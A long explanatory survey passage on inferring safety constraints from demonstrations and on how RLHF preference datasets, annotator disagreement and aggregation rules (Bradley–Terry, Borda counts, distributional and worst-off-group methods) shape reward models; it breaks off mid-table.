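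Identifying the constraint exactly is far more demanding. It generally requires one suitably different expert policy for each combination of place and action, or 180 policies for a 6-by-6 grid with five actions. The constraint must also reduce the reward each expert gets. The same paper treats exact recovery as a misleading goal for realistic problems and instead proves that an agent trained with the learned constraint can perform as well as the expert while being about as safe.

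*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that a rule everybody obeys can't always be written as one shared penalty added to each person's own reward. Suppose carts may take a short cut through a ward on at most one run in ten. One driver gains 1 point each time from the short cut and another gains 5, and both use it exactly as often as the rule allows. A penalty of 1 would explain the first driver, who would be indifferent and might use it on a tenth of runs, but the second would then use it every time. A penalty of 5 would explain the second driver, but the first would then never use it. An absolute ban can be written as a shared penalty, since any sufficiently large one stops both drivers.

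Lindner and colleagues do not split the reward. They assume that all the demonstrators behaved safely, and allow any behaviour whose average features are a mixture of the demonstrators' averages. If every driver is safe, a cart that copies the wall-hugger on some runs and another driver on the rest is safe too, whatever their reasons for driving that way. Lindner and colleagues prove that this is the largest set of behaviours that the demonstrations alone can guarantee to be safe. With five drivers, the set can be very restrictive. It excludes, for example, driving further from the wall than any of them did.

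None of these methods uses people's reactions to a violation. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a newcomer can learn from them. The newcomer joins a simulated community, such as the customers of a café, that has an arbitrary rule, such as which door to leave by. Agents are physically able to break the rule, but everyone can see the sanction that follows. At least one other agent breaks it in every episode, so the newcomer can learn from that agent's mistake. The best language model tested completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of cases. The models sometimes corrected themselves after being sanctioned, but they made poor use of sanctions on others. A cart that learned only from its own reprimands would have to break each of the hospital's rules at least once to learn them.

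### Fitting the split to five drivers

GRID is the hardest of these methods to use in the corridor because it needs the drivers' rewards, and the hospital only has recordings of what they did. The hospital could first run IRL on each driver and then use GRID to split the results. But many rewards fit one driver's runs, so the five inferred rewards may differ for reasons unrelated to the drivers, and GRID would treat those differences as personal.

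The coverage GRID needs is also hard to get from competent staff. In the game world, Chang and colleagues took a quarter of their 2,000 runs from agents at the start of training, when they still made many mistakes, and the rest from later stages. The hospital would need recordings of people making mistakes, such as driving carts into beds, or a simulator in which they could make them.

Chen and colleagues' method suits the hospital better, since it learns from runs and needs only a label for each style, which can be the driver's name. With a penalty on the absolute size of the personal rewards, the wall-hugger's habit would mostly stay in that driver's personal reward, and stopping at the crossing would go into the shared reward because all five do it. The hospital must still choose the penalty's weight, which has a large effect. If the weight is close to zero, each driver can keep a complete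 private reward, as in GRID's collapse. If it is very large, the personal rewards vanish and the method becomes ordinary IRL on pooled runs. The hospital should therefore fit the model with several weights and see whether the cart's distance from the wall changes. If it does, the distance depends on the chosen weight, and the hospital would do better to ask its staff how close the cart should drive.

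## What annotators disagree about in language-model preference data

Public datasets now hold hundreds of thousands of human judgments of language models' replies, and annotators often contradict one another. Some want different things, some read the question differently, and some are tired or barely look at the replies. How well researchers can identify the reason from a dataset depends on how its designers collected the judgments.

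### Who gives the labels

Early RLHF relied on small pools of people. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) count only 115 annotators behind HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. Each annotator judged about 1,470 comparisons on average. Only one person judged each comparison, and the public version doesn't show who. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a pattern comes from all 115 people or from a few prolific ones.

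For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries about their backgrounds and values, then had them talk to 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts, saw up to four replies and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset keeps each person's ratings separate and links them to that person's survey answers through a pseudonymous ID. But two people's ratings may differ only because they asked about different things.

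In two later datasets, several people labeled the same items. Zhang, Milli and colleagues built Community Alignment with annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and also recorded who gave each label. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited annotators for general questions and specialists for science, programming and 13 languages other than English.

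| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | People per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 | 115 | 1 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 10 or more on 2,582 prompts |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | over 6,400 | 3 to 5 |

### Instructions, filters and choice of replies

Community Alignment told its annotators to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences". HelpSteer3 gave its annotators rules that put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, clarity, length and complexity, and told them to slightly prefer the shorter reply if two seem tied. These rules settle some matters of taste in advance. Disagreement in Community Alignment may show that people want different things, while disagreement in HelpSteer3 may only show that annotators read the rules differently.

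HelpSteer3 also removes much of the disagreement that remains. Annotators score each pair from −3 to 3, with no zero. Wang and colleagues keep the three scores that agree most and drop the item if those three differ by more than two points. With five annotators, every item passes as long as nobody rejects both replies, because at least three people must favour the same reply and any three scores on one side are within two points of each other. Even random scores from five annotators would always pass, while random scores from three would pass 28% of the time.

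After this filtering, HelpSteer3 has a weighted kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and the weighted version penalises larger disagreements more. HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the series, has a weighted kappa of 0.39 when all the labels are kept. The two datasets differ in other ways, but the 0.89 is clearly a better measure of agreement among the labels kept after filtering than of agreement among the annotators overall.

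The choice of replies can also hide disagreement, because people can't prefer an option they never see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that the English replies of 21 language models matched only 41% of their preferences. When a model independently wrote four replies to the same prompt, 60–80% of the sets had no reply that reflected traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first. Asking for four replies with diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15% to 60%. Similarly, if the hospital showed its staff only runs down the middle of the corridor, the wall-hugger would appear to have no unusual preference.

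### What the disputed replies have in common

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the cases that filters usually remove. They used all the individual labels from HelpSteer2 and from MultiPref, which has four judgments per comparison from a pool of 189 people. They counted a comparison as diverging if annotators chose different replies, unless every preference was slight or a tie. In MultiPref, 39% of comparisons diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref comparisons and 15% of all HelpSteer2 comparisons.

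The researchers then read samples of these comparisons and assigned causes to each, often more than one.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Length of the reply | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals (four kinds) | 4–20% each | 0–4% each |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

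One user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", meaning a kind of database. One reply introduced itself as a server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are sensible readings of the request. In another case, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the replies ran to 356 and 53 words. Annotators also disagreed about whether a model should refuse at all and which of two refusals was better.

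*Diverging Preferences* concludes that most disagreement comes from individual predilections rather than annotators' errors. The table can't establish that, because all its categories describe the request or the replies, and none covers an annotator who clicked without reading. If a careless person chose the long answer about necklaces, the researchers would probably attribute the disagreement to length. The percentages also cover only the comparisons that diverged, and replies often differ in length even when everyone agrees. Showing that length causes disagreement would require evidence that annotators split more often when lengths differ more.

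The percentages are also rough. The researchers developed their categories on 100 examples from each dataset and checked them on 50 more, so a figure of 20% could easily be off by about ten points. Three of them assigned causes to the same examples and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of just under 0.6. Still, the examples of unclear requests are persuasive because anyone can read the prompt and see two possible tasks.

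### Which preferences last, and which groups share them

Showing that preferences last requires evidence from the same people at different times. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years after the original study. Each had written a short statement in 2023 about how an AI should behave. When they saw their statements again, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, although 47% made edits, mostly small ones.

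Their judgments of particular conversations were less consistent. Participants talked to four models side by side, then rated and ranked them. They ranked their highest-rated model first only 69% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A real change of mind is unlikely to explain most of the mismatch, because they gave both answers in the same session about the same conversations. People can waver between two acceptable replies even when their general principles stay the same for years.

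A model trained to use each participant's own 2023 ratings scored only 1.5 points higher out of 100 than one trained on everybody's ratings together. The gain may be small because lasting personal tastes are weak, or because the data were limited. The median PRISM participant supplied just 19 comparisons, and PRISM instructed its models to keep replies under 50 words. That limit left participants little room to disagree about length, the most common apparent cause of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*.

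People also agree about some qualities much more than others. In the original PRISM survey, participants rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful replies between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. Their ratings of how important it was for a model to reflect their own values averaged 54 and varied widely.

Nationality doesn't explain most of this variety. In the survey of 15,000 people, each of the five countries had many respondents who favoured traditional replies and many who favoured secular ones. The same was true of replies that stressed self-expression or security. However, some of the variety within countries is probably noise, because each person's position on a scale is the average of only about seven choices, and even people who clicked at random would have spread out around the middle.

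### Does a label express a preference at all?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers should settle this question before deciding how to combine labels. They distinguish genuine preferences from three other kinds of answer:

- a non-attitude, where someone has no view but answers anyway
- a constructed preference, which someone forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind
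- a measurement artefact, where the task itself fails, for example because someone misreads it.

Their search for contradictory ratings in PRISM covered 683 pairs of near-identical items, each pair rated by one person. In 136 pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They also report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. For both figures to hold, at least half of the annotators must together have supplied no more than about a third of the pairs, so many of the individual rates probably rest on very few pairs.

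Of 44 inconsistent ratings of exactly the same exchange, Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. They classified all the inconsistent ratings of generic content as non-attitudes, but this follows from their definition, which reserves that category for content that gives people no plausible basis for a preference.

In the most striking case, a PRISM participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The participant may well have been indifferent, but the other replies shown alongside it could also explain the difference. Participants saw several replies at once, and a plain greeting might get 100 beside three bad replies and 10 beside three better ones. Repeating the whole set of replies would show whether the others had influenced the score.

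A second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The researchers identified three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. In 17% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. Wording evidently affected some answers, but three pairs are too few to show how common this is. Rating harm is also a different task from choosing a reply.

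The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Leaving out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 19% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency is biased and won't average out. Another possible explanation is that someone who rates everything as extremely harmful is automatically consistent. Removing inconsistent annotators would then remove people with moderate views as well as people with no views.

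*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when someone changes their answer. Fifty annotators compared pairs of AI replies and then explained their choices. Four times per annotator, the explanation page presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. Annotators failed to report 91% of these swaps. One annotator had picked a reply about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then defended the rejected reply by praising a detail that only the rejected reply contained.

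Wu argues that annotators' preferences depend on how researchers elicit them. The experiment swapped people's answers after they had chosen and measured whether they noticed. It doesn't show that they would choose differently if asked again, and ordinary annotation software doesn't swap answers. Some people may also have noticed the swap but said nothing, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of it.

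The result casts doubt on whether people's written explanations show why they chose a reply. It also makes the 92% figure from PRISM-X less convincing, because people who readily accept a choice they never made may also readily endorse a statement that a researcher says is theirs.

### Strain that affects many annotators at once

An annotator's state can change during a shift, and many annotators may work under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that strain could make annotators favour replies that offer immediate comfort and validation. The strain might come from distressing prompts in the comparisons or from earlier work screening harmful material.

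If 20% of labels come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply, the overall preference for that reply rises by 3 points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only measure the biased figure more precisely. If errors are also correlated within teams, the labels carry less information than the same number of independent labels. For example, 1,000 annotators in teams of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each team, provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

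All these numbers are hypothetical. The paper contains no measurements of annotators, and most of the evidence it cites about strain comes from content moderation. It contributes a list of things to check. The hypothesis gains support if preferences drift within sessions, or if many annotators shift together when their working conditions change, after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions. Stable preferences would weaken it. These checks need timestamps, and the within-session check also needs annotator IDs.

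Most of the paper's formal predictions are about how trained models reply, such as whether they become especially comforting when users are distressed. Comforting replies would be weak evidence about annotators, since a company may deliberately train a model to be comforting, as the paper acknowledges.

### Telling the causes apart

Repeated questions separate lasting preferences from momentary noise, but identifying the cause usually takes a further comparison.

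| Possible causes | What to check |
|---|---|
| Personal taste or group difference | Compare people within one group. Personal taste still divides them. |
| Personal taste or unclear question | Reword the question so that it has only one reading. Differences in taste remain. |
| Personal taste or fatigue | Repeat the question when the person is rested. An answer based on taste stays the same. |
| Personal taste or carelessness | Repeat the question with the replies in swapped positions. Someone with a real taste still picks the same reply. |
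| Group difference or unclear question | Ask each group what the question meant, then specify one meaning. A real group difference remains. |
| Group difference or fatigue | Compare the groups early in equally long shifts. A difference due to fatigue shrinks. |
| Group difference or carelessness | Add items with an obvious answer. A careless group misses more of them. |
| Unclear question or fatigue | Look at the start of each session. An unclear question divides rested people too. |
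| Unclear question or carelessness | Look at clearly worded items. Careless people contradict themselves there too. |
| Fatigue or carelessness | Follow errors over time. Fatigue builds up and eases after a break. |

A consistent misreading, such as taking "helpful" to mean "informative", looks like a personal taste when comparisons are repeated. So does a habit of always choosing the longer reply to save effort, even when the replies swap places. In PRISM-X, each extra 100 characters in a first reply multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.57. Padding a reply with repetition would help show whether people value the extra detail or are using length as a shortcut.

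Standard attention tests are so easy that passing them doesn't rule out carelessness. In one Community Alignment test, the prompt asked for a school science essay, and the four replies were an essay, a recipe, a joke and a text about a Mediterranean cruise. The project removed more than 350 annotators for failing this and other quality checks, but someone could pass this test and still skim when comparing two decent essays. Ghafouri and colleagues reject inattention as the main explanation for inconsistencies partly because they persist among people who pass attention checks, but passing an easy check is only weak evidence that someone read the harder items carefully.

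### Mostly error or mostly legitimate difference?

*Diverging Preferences* and Ghafouri and colleagues draw nearly opposite conclusions, but their evidence is compatible, and neither establishes what share of disagreement is error. *Diverging Preferences* looked at what disputed replies had in common but didn't test whether anyone would give the same answer again. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions within each person's answers, which can't show how much of the disagreement between people would last.

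Annotators disagree partly because of error and partly because of legitimate differences. Many disputed requests have two sensible readings, which would be hard to explain if all disagreement were error. But legitimate differences don't explain why, in nearly a third of cases, people rated one model highest and ranked another first within a single session. There is probably more noise when replies are about equally good, and more lasting disagreement over refusals and values.

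Disagreements over unclear requests, about a fifth of the disputed comparisons, don't fit either view. The annotators may have made no mistake and may share the same values, but have imagined different users. Averaging their answers would favour the more popular reading, and personalising would treat a guess about the user's meaning as the annotator's taste. A model would often do better to ask the user what they meant.

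Settling the balance would take repeated judgments, but Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used RLHF datasets rarely have anyone rate the same output twice. Community Alignment has answers from at least ten people on each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers could ask some of those people to judge a few hundred of the prompts again. PRISM-X shows that such a follow-up is practical, since about a third of the original participants returned after two years.

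## What happens when annotators are pooled into one reward

Most reward models train on all annotators' labels together, with no record of who gave which, regardless of why the annotators disagree. Each reply gets one score, even when people's preferences differ. How much each person influences that score depends on details few developers would choose on purpose, such as how many labels each person gave.

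### One annotator's habit

Suppose five annotators compare pairs of replies that differ only in length. One supplies half the labels and always picks the longer reply. The other four supply an eighth each and have no preference, so they pick the longer reply half the time. The longer reply wins 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75% of comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry model gives it a lead of ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 points. Anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that people in general like long replies.

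The obvious fix is to weight annotators equally, so that each one's labels count for a fifth of the total. The longer reply then wins 60% of comparisons and leads by 0.41. Weighting loses some precision, since the weighted labels carry about as much information as three quarters as many unweighted ones. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, used a simpler method in an experiment on summaries. They took the five most prolific workers and randomly cut each one's labels to 5,373, the number supplied by the least prolific of the five.

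Even a small lead can have a large effect on the trained model. In the standard method, training multiplies the original model's odds of giving one reply rather than another by exp(t × lead), where t sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the original model gave long and short replies equally often and t is 5, the trained model gives the longer reply 99.6% of the time with a lead of 1.10. With a lead of 0.41, it still does so 88% of the time, although four of the five annotators don't care.

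A majority vote also strengthens the habit. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent developers reduce several people's answers to the majority's choice before training. If all five annotators judge every pair and one always picks the longer reply, that reply wins whenever at least two of the other four also pick it. If those four choose at random, this happens 11 times in 16, so the longer reply gets 69% of the majority labels, up from 60% with equal weights.

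Equal weighting leaves other problems unsolved. If only the prolific annotator judged medical questions, no weighting can supply anyone else's view of those answers. The weights don't indicate whether that annotator represents a fifth of users or one in a thousand. Equal weighting also counts careless answers as much as considered ones. In the harm ratings that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examined, it gives the lower, less stable ratings the same influence as the higher, steadier ones.

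### How much people care

Weights can't restore strength of feeling either, because a comparison doesn't record it. Suppose 70% of users gain 1 point from a reply and 30% lose 10. The majority label favours the reply, but its average value is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users have well-off parents and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on everyone's comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users but badly hurts those who need the money.

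Ratings would help in principle, since a model fitted to them by least squares recovers the average rating. But people use rating scales differently, and those who exaggerate have more influence on the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by the chance that a random voter prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda scores.

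At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each reply equals the reply's average win rate in the data, which is its Borda count. A higher score improves a reply's predicted chances against every opponent, and so raises its predicted average. A reply with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

This assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every reply. Real reward models compute all their scores from shared parameters, so they can contradict even a unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward built as a weighted sum of features can rank one reply above another that every annotator prefers. The weights have to fit all the comparisons at once, and the best overall fit may get the unanimous one wrong.

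A Borda count also depends on which alternatives people see. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of person:

| | First reply | Second reply | Third reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A's reward | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B's reward | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

If the third reply makes up 2% of the replies in the comparisons, direct preference optimization (DPO) correctly ranks the second reply highest. At 4%, it ranks the first reply highest, although nobody's preferences have changed and the data are unlimited. Shirali and colleagues also estimated rewards from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each answer appeared could change the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions and the top answer for 9%.

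Near-copies cause a similar problem, because a model that writes ten versions of one answer changes what every other answer is compared against. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes giving an answer less weight when others closely resemble it, which requires choosing how to measure resemblance.

Borda counts tend to favour compromises. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of people give long summaries 4 points, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. Another third swap the scores for long and short, and the rest give medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count, since they win 50.3% of comparisons against either of the others. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". It is only a fault if the aim is the highest average, because a designer who wanted to leave nobody with a zero would also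 choose medium.

Annotators can also manipulate a Borda count. Suppose three annotators rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and two others rank them B, A, C. Reply A has the highest count. If the two who prefer B falsely rank C above A, B wins.

### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which keeps the pooled data but learns a distribution of scores for each reply. In the simpler version, the scores follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and

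P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A reply that everyone finds fairly good beats nearly every bad reply and loses to nearly every excellent one. A reply that half the people love and half hate wins about half the time against both. Across many comparisons, this difference lets the method estimate the spread without knowing who gave which label. The other version, called categorical, learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores.

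The method was tested on HH-RLHF, where half the labels say which reply was more helpful and half say which was less harmful. The replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% when the two sets were combined. The drop showed that the combined labels followed two criteria, even though the model had no information about which criterion each label followed.

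The researchers also used prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one.

| Reward model, trained on both halves | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, using the lowest 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
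| Categorical, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, using the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

So the improvement came from scoring each reply by the low end of its distribution. That makes sense for safety, where one serious objection may be enough to reject a reply, but in matters of taste it would penalise any reply that a few annotators dislike. The distribution's spread also mixes lasting differences between people with momentary noise. It can show that a reply is disputed, but not whether the dispute comes from one unusual annotator or half the group.

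### Averaging rewards instead of labels

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single model should aim for the average of its users' rewards when the users differ and it can't tell them apart. Since only the differences between a person's scores affect their choices, adding ten to all of one person's scores shouldn't change the group's ranking. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards meet this requirement.

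If annotators' scores are pooled by taking the minimum, adding a constant to one person's scores can change which reply ranks higher. Suppose one person scores two replies 3 and 1, and another scores them 0 and 1. The second reply has the higher minimum, 1 against 0. If we add ten to the second person's scores, the first reply has the higher minimum, 3 against 1. The first reply has the higher average in both cases.

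A quirk can still do harm when annotators' rewards are averaged. The Bradley–Terry model treats consistency as strength of preference, so it counts an unthinking habit as a very strong preference. An annotator who picks the longer reply 99% of the time gives longer replies a lead of 4.6 points. Averaged with four annotators who have no length preference, the lead is 0.92, more than twice what it would be if everyone's labels were pooled with equal weight. If the annotator never picks the shorter reply, the estimated lead is infinite unless partial pooling shrinks it.

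Since anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average reward, Shirali and colleagues propose three ways to use more information. The least demanding corrects DPO with their earlier estimate of how much rewards vary, which requires only pairs of labels from the same person. When people differ, the pooled win rate is usually closer to 50% than the average reward would imply, so the correction increases the estimated lead. The correction is approximate and can fail badly when a minority feels strongly. In the earlier hospital example, where a fifth of the staff strongly preferred the wall, it would raise the middle's lead from 0.34 to about 0.55, although the average reward favours the wall.

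With a label from every type of person on every comparison, an exact method is possible. If three types prefer A to B by d₁, d₂ and d₃ points, the odds that all three choose A rather than all three choosing B are

exp(d₁) × exp(d₂) × exp(d₃) = exp(d₁ + d₂ + d₃).

Taking the logarithm and dividing by three gives the average lead. This wastes data because it uses only the unanimous comparisons, and five indifferent people agree on only one comparison in 16. But Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct training method of this kind that reaches the right policy must discard every comparison on which the types disagree.

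They tried this on Llama-3-8B, with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for models trained with DPO. However, the researchers redrew the simulated answers to each comparison until all three types agreed. Real annotators would have had to supply the discarded rounds too.

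The third option avoids this waste by fitting a separate reward model for each type, averaging the models' scores and relabeling the data with the averages. It requires training an extra model per type and knowing the types.

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters, with 20 each preferring concise, detailed or technical replies. One pooled reward agreed with 46.9% of the raters' choices, which is worse than guessing, while separate rewards for three inferred groups agreed with 67.9%. Because no taste had a majority, the result is better evidence that a compromise between incompatible tastes can suit almost nobody than that pooling lets the majority dominate, as the paper concludes.

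### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tries to raise the reward of the worst-off group of annotators instead of averaging. The method uses expectation-maximisation to sort annotators into a preset number of groups and fits a reward for each. At every training step, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model to increase that reward.

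They first measured how a single pooled reward treats a minority, using GPT-4 to play two groups of annotators with different tastes.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

Most of the damage had occurred by 2:1, so a group doesn't have to be tiny to lose out.

Across three such pairs of groups, the minority preferred replies from the worst-off method to the original model's in 56–60% of cases, compared with 45–46% for a pooled reward trained on a 10:1 mix of the two groups. But the worst-off method was trained on an even mix, and a pooled reward trained on an even mix reached 52–54%. With only 50 test prompts, the remaining gap could be chance. The worst-off method also needs extra data to identify the worst-off group. According to *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), when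 that group differs greatly from the others, the extra amount falls with the fourth power of the difference.

In a small sample, the worst-off group may be one person. Suppose four annotators score a concise reply 5 and a long one 3, while a fifth scores them 0 and 1. The concise reply averages 4.0 and the long one 2.6, but the worst-off rule chooses the long reply because the fifth annotator scored it higher. It would still choose the long reply if 999 people shared the majority's view. With two groups, the sorting step would tend to put the fifth annotator in a separate group, as it would the wall-hugger among the drivers. The comparisons also don't give everyone's scores the same zero point, so the fifth annotator may seem worst off only because that person's scores start lower.

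### Rules between the minimum and the average

Park and colleagues offer a family of rules with one adjustable number, α. If N people give a reply rewards r₁ to r_N, its group score is

(1/α) × ln[(exp(αr₁) + … + exp(αr_N)) / N].

As α approaches zero, the formula gives the average reward. Large negative values of α give a result close to the lowest reward, and large positive values give one close to the highest. The table applies the formula to the same example, first with four people in the majority and then with 99.

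| α | Concise, 5 people | Long, 5 people | Concise, 100 people | Long, 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| −0.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| 0 (average) | 4.0 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

With α = −1, the eccentric decides the outcome in a group of five but not in a group of 100. A developer who has few annotators and wants to protect minorities would do better with a mildly negative α than with the minimum.

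Park and colleagues also consider asking people for probabilities instead of choices. In their example, one person assigns probabilities of 60% and 40% to two answers, and everyone else assigns 20% and 80%. The minimum rule takes the lowest figure for each answer, 20% and 40%, and rescales them to 33% and 67%. If the first person instead reports 87% and 13%, the group result becomes 60% and 40%, that person's original figures, however many others there are. If they report 100% and 0%, the group result is also 100% and 0%.

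To discourage exaggeration, Park and colleagues would charge people according to how far their report moves the result away from what others want. They prove that reporting honestly is then everyone's best strategy. But under the minimum rule, an eccentric who is sincerely certain would still get their way.

### Proposals from voting theory

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should use voting theory to decide whose feedback to collect, in what form, and how to combine it. One method rooted in that theory is Nash learning, which looks for a policy whose replies are preferred at least half the time to those of any other policy. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy it finds alternates randomly among the three.

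*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares Nash learning with pooled rewards by their distortion, the worst-case ratio between the highest average utility any policy could achieve and the average utility the learned policy achieves. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number β describes how reliably people choose what they prefer. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. At β = 10, for example, even the best method might achieve only a fifth of the highest possible average utility. Nash learning matches this limit. The distortion of a pooled reward is at least about twice as high for large β, and can be far higher when training must also keep the model close to its original behaviour.

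These are worst cases, and Nash learning still relies on win rates. If there are only two replies and nothing keeps the model near its starting point, the model always gives the reply that wins more often. It would therefore give the reply with an average value of −2.3, and the longer reply in the five-annotator example.

The methods need different information about annotators:

| Method | What it needs to know |
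|---|---|
| Pooled reward, distributional learning, Nash learning | Nothing |
| Equal weights | Who gave each label |
| Corrected DPO | Which pairs of labels came from the same person |
| Training on unanimous comparisons | A label from every type on every comparison |
| Averaging rewards | Each type's reward and how common the type is |
| Worst-off group | Who gave each label, the number of groups and a common zero |
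| Park and colleagues' rules | Each person's reward or stated probabilities |

### When several answers are acceptable

Choosing one best reply can also discard good answers that nobody objects to. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year of Malaysia's independence. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another is 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

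Twenty Malaysians judged replies to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5-Nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-Preview supplied three replies per prompt, and three participants marked each reply as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two replies were each acceptable to two or more of the three judges. Picking a single winner for those prompts would discard at least one reply that most judges accepted.

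However, participants accepted 65% of all replies, and that alone could explain the result. If judges accepted 65% of replies at random, each reply would have a 72% chance of being accepted by at least two judges, and about 80% of prompts would have two or more such replies. If all three judges must accept a reply, the share of prompts expected by chance falls to 18%, and the study found 21.5%. The study shows that people often accept several replies, but gives little evidence that they agree on which ones. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which examined labels for hateful and offensive posts, acknowledges that three annotators per post are too few to tell real differences in standards from misreadings.

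Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, but one trained on their data would give two equally accepted replies roughly equal scores. Most of the loss would therefore come from training that pushes hard towards the highest score. Halpern and colleagues describe fitting a small set of rewards instead, which together reproduce the observed split in choices. A system could then show several answers, or pick one at random in those proportions. In the five-annotator example, picking at random with equal weights would give the longer reply 60% of the time instead of 88%.

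## Reward models that record whose preference a label expresses

Suppose 51% of users prefer one of two answers and 49% prefer the other. A system that always gives the first answer disappoints 49% of users every time. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out that picking at random in those proportions instead disappoints everybody about half the time. Choosing the answer based on who is asking could satisfy both groups, but the reward model then needs the person as an input, and every training label needs an annotator ID.

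### Four designs

Write x for a reply together with its prompt. The main designs differ in what they keep common to everybody:

| Design | Reward for person i | Common to everybody | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned vector | r(x, vᵢ) | The network r | A list of numbers, vᵢ |
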